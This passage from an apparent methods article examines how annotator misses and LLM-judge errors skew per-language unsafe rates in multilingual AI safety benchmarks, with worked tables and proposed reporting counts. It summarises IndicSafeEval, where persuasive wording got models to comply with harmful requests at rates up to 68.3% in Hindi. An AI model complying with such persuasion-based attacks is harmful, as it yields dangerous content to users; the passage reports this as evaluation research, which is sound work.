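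Correcting each language separately requires enough unsafe outputs in each to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Suppose a sample of 50 contains 15 unsafe outputs and the judge finds 14 of them. The judge's sensitivity could be from about 70% to 99%. A reported unsafe rate of 10% could then mean a true rate between 10% and 14%, even without false alarms. That range is wide enough to cover most of the differences between languages in RedVox.

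### A judge that is right where people are wrong

As in the first invented example, a judge that flags an unsafe output both annotators missed appears to have made a false alarm. If the annotators miss more unsafe outputs in one language, the judge appears to perform worse in that language.

Suppose that a perfect judge labels the outputs in the invented example, and researchers compare it with the adjudicated human labels:

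| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the judge marks unsafe | 100 | 120 |
| Confirmed by the human labels | 95 | 84 |
| Judge's measured precision | 95% | 70% |
| Judge's measured macro F1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Judge's own unsafe rate | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Rate after correcting it to the human labels | 9.5% | 8.4% |

Readers would wrongly conclude that the judge, rather than the human annotators, is unreliable in language B. Measured against the human labels, the judge has perfect sensitivity, but its specificity in B appears to be only 96.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore lowers the judge's rate for B from 12.0%, which is correct, to 8.4%, and this brings back the reversed ranking.

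Researchers would even prefer a judge that missed exactly the same unsafe outputs as the annotators, because it would score a perfect 1 in both languages.

In RedVox, the judge's macro F1 was 0.92 in English and 0.85 in Spanish. The judge may have been less accurate on Spanish responses, or the Spanish human labels may have contained more errors. The difference may also be due to chance, since each score is based on 50 responses. An expert could reread the Spanish responses on which the judge and the final human label differed. This would show which label was right in those cases, but it wouldn't reveal unsafe responses that both had marked safe.

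This question is open in the audit by Zhou and colleagues, in which two people labelled 185 responses for unsafe content. They agreed that 14 were unsafe and 168 were safe, disagreed about one, and had an uncertain rating on two. The team then judged one of those last three unsafe and the other two safe, for a total of 15 unsafe responses.

The main judge marked 20 responses unsafe, six of which the human labels called safe. Both annotators must have marked at least four of those six safe, because adjudication had decided only two of the safe labels. If the human labels were right about all six, the judge's precision was 70%. If the judge was right about just four that both annotators had marked safe, there were 19 unsafe responses instead of 15, and the annotators had jointly missed about a fifth of them. Their kappa of 0.963 is consistent with either possibility.

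### What these evaluations disclose

*IndicSafe* and *IndicSafeEval* both compare Indian languages, and both rely on a language model to set their published rates.

*IndicSafe* used GPT-4o to label 60,000 responses in twelve languages. Human annotators labelled 3,000 of them, or about 250 per language if the sample was evenly balanced, and a senior reviewer adjudicated the final labels. Only a subset of the 3,000 had more than one annotator, and the kappa of 0.67 between annotators describes that subset. In the rest, a miss by one annotator was enough to put a wrong "safe" into the reference labels.

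The benchmark also capped every response at 200 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This cap may leave less room for a harmful answer in some languages, which would affect the safety rate even if every label were correct.

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasive wording gets models to comply with harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored each response, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. People assessed the quality of the translated prompts, but this doesn't show how well Gemini recognises harm in each language.

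For one model, attacks succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi and 23.2% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn against reading lower rates in Punjabi and Marathi as better safety, because a model that writes a language poorly may give answers too short or incoherent to count as harmful. A judge that misses more harm in Punjabi because it is worse at the language would also lower the measured Punjabi rate. Missed harm alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Hindi and Punjabi, but interpreting smaller gaps would require human labels in each language.

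The other four evaluations differ most in how many people read each output:

| Evaluation | Who set the published rates | Outputs people labelled | People per output | How disputes were settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoldi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 250 | Two | By a third rater |
| Vij and colleagues | People | All | One in Farsi and Telugu; varied elsewhere | Human label replaced the judge's |
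| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | 3,000 | More than one for a subset | By a senior reviewer |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 185 | Two | By the authors |

Zhou's team hid the model, the arrangement of languages and the judges' labels from its two raters, so they were better protected against anchoring than the Japanese annotators. However, the team sampled only five or six responses for each combination of model and language arrangement. That sample is large enough to check the judges overall, but too small to tell whether the judges or the raters missed more unsafe responses when the harmful part of a request was in Spanish.

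Savoldi et al. and Zhou et al. both describe rereading outputs only when their labels were disputed or uncertain. Neither describes a random audit, in each language, of outputs that annotators agreed were safe. The SynthAVE audit of product descriptions reread labels separately in four languages, so such an audit is practical. It would even have been feasible to reread all 168 responses that both of Zhou et al.'s raters marked safe.

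### Counts that let readers judge a rate

To tell whether a language's safety rate is too high, readers need to see, for that language, the number of outputs in each cell of the annotators' two-by-two table, the adjudicator's decisions and audit results, not just an agreement figure and a percentage.

For the invented example, such a report might look like this. It assumes that an expert in each language reread a random 200 of the agreed-safe outputs and found about as many errors as one would expect:

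| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both annotators said safe | 905 | 916 |
| Annotators disagreed | 15 | 30 |
| Both annotators said unsafe | 80 | 54 |
| Disagreements adjudicated as unsafe | 15 | 30 |
| Agreed-safe outputs audited | 200 | 200 |
| Audited outputs found unsafe | 1 | 8 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Estimated unsafe rate after the audit | 10.0% | 12.1% |
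| 95% interval | 9.6% to 12.0% | 10.3% to 15.4% |

The intervals overlap, so the audit does not firmly establish that A is safer, but it leaves no basis for saying that B is. As with any such audit, the intervals do not account for harm the expert misses or for how the model would respond to other prompts.

It would help if multilingual evaluations reported how many responses were off-topic or incomprehensible. RedVox reports such responses separately as "safe by accident" when they are harmless. It would also help to report how many responses were in a language other than the prompt's, because a Telugu safety rate based mostly on English answers is weak evidence of safety in Telugu. Readers should know how many people labelled each output and whether they could see one another's labels or the judge's.

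If a judge sets the published rates, its errors need the same treatment. For each language, the report should give the number of human-labelled unsafe outputs that the judge caught and missed, and the number of human-labelled safe outputs that it passed and flagged. The Japanese team's tables give these counts for two models, so readers can see that the judge missed 53% of the responses people had marked unacceptable, which the 18.9% discrepancy rate alone would not have shown.
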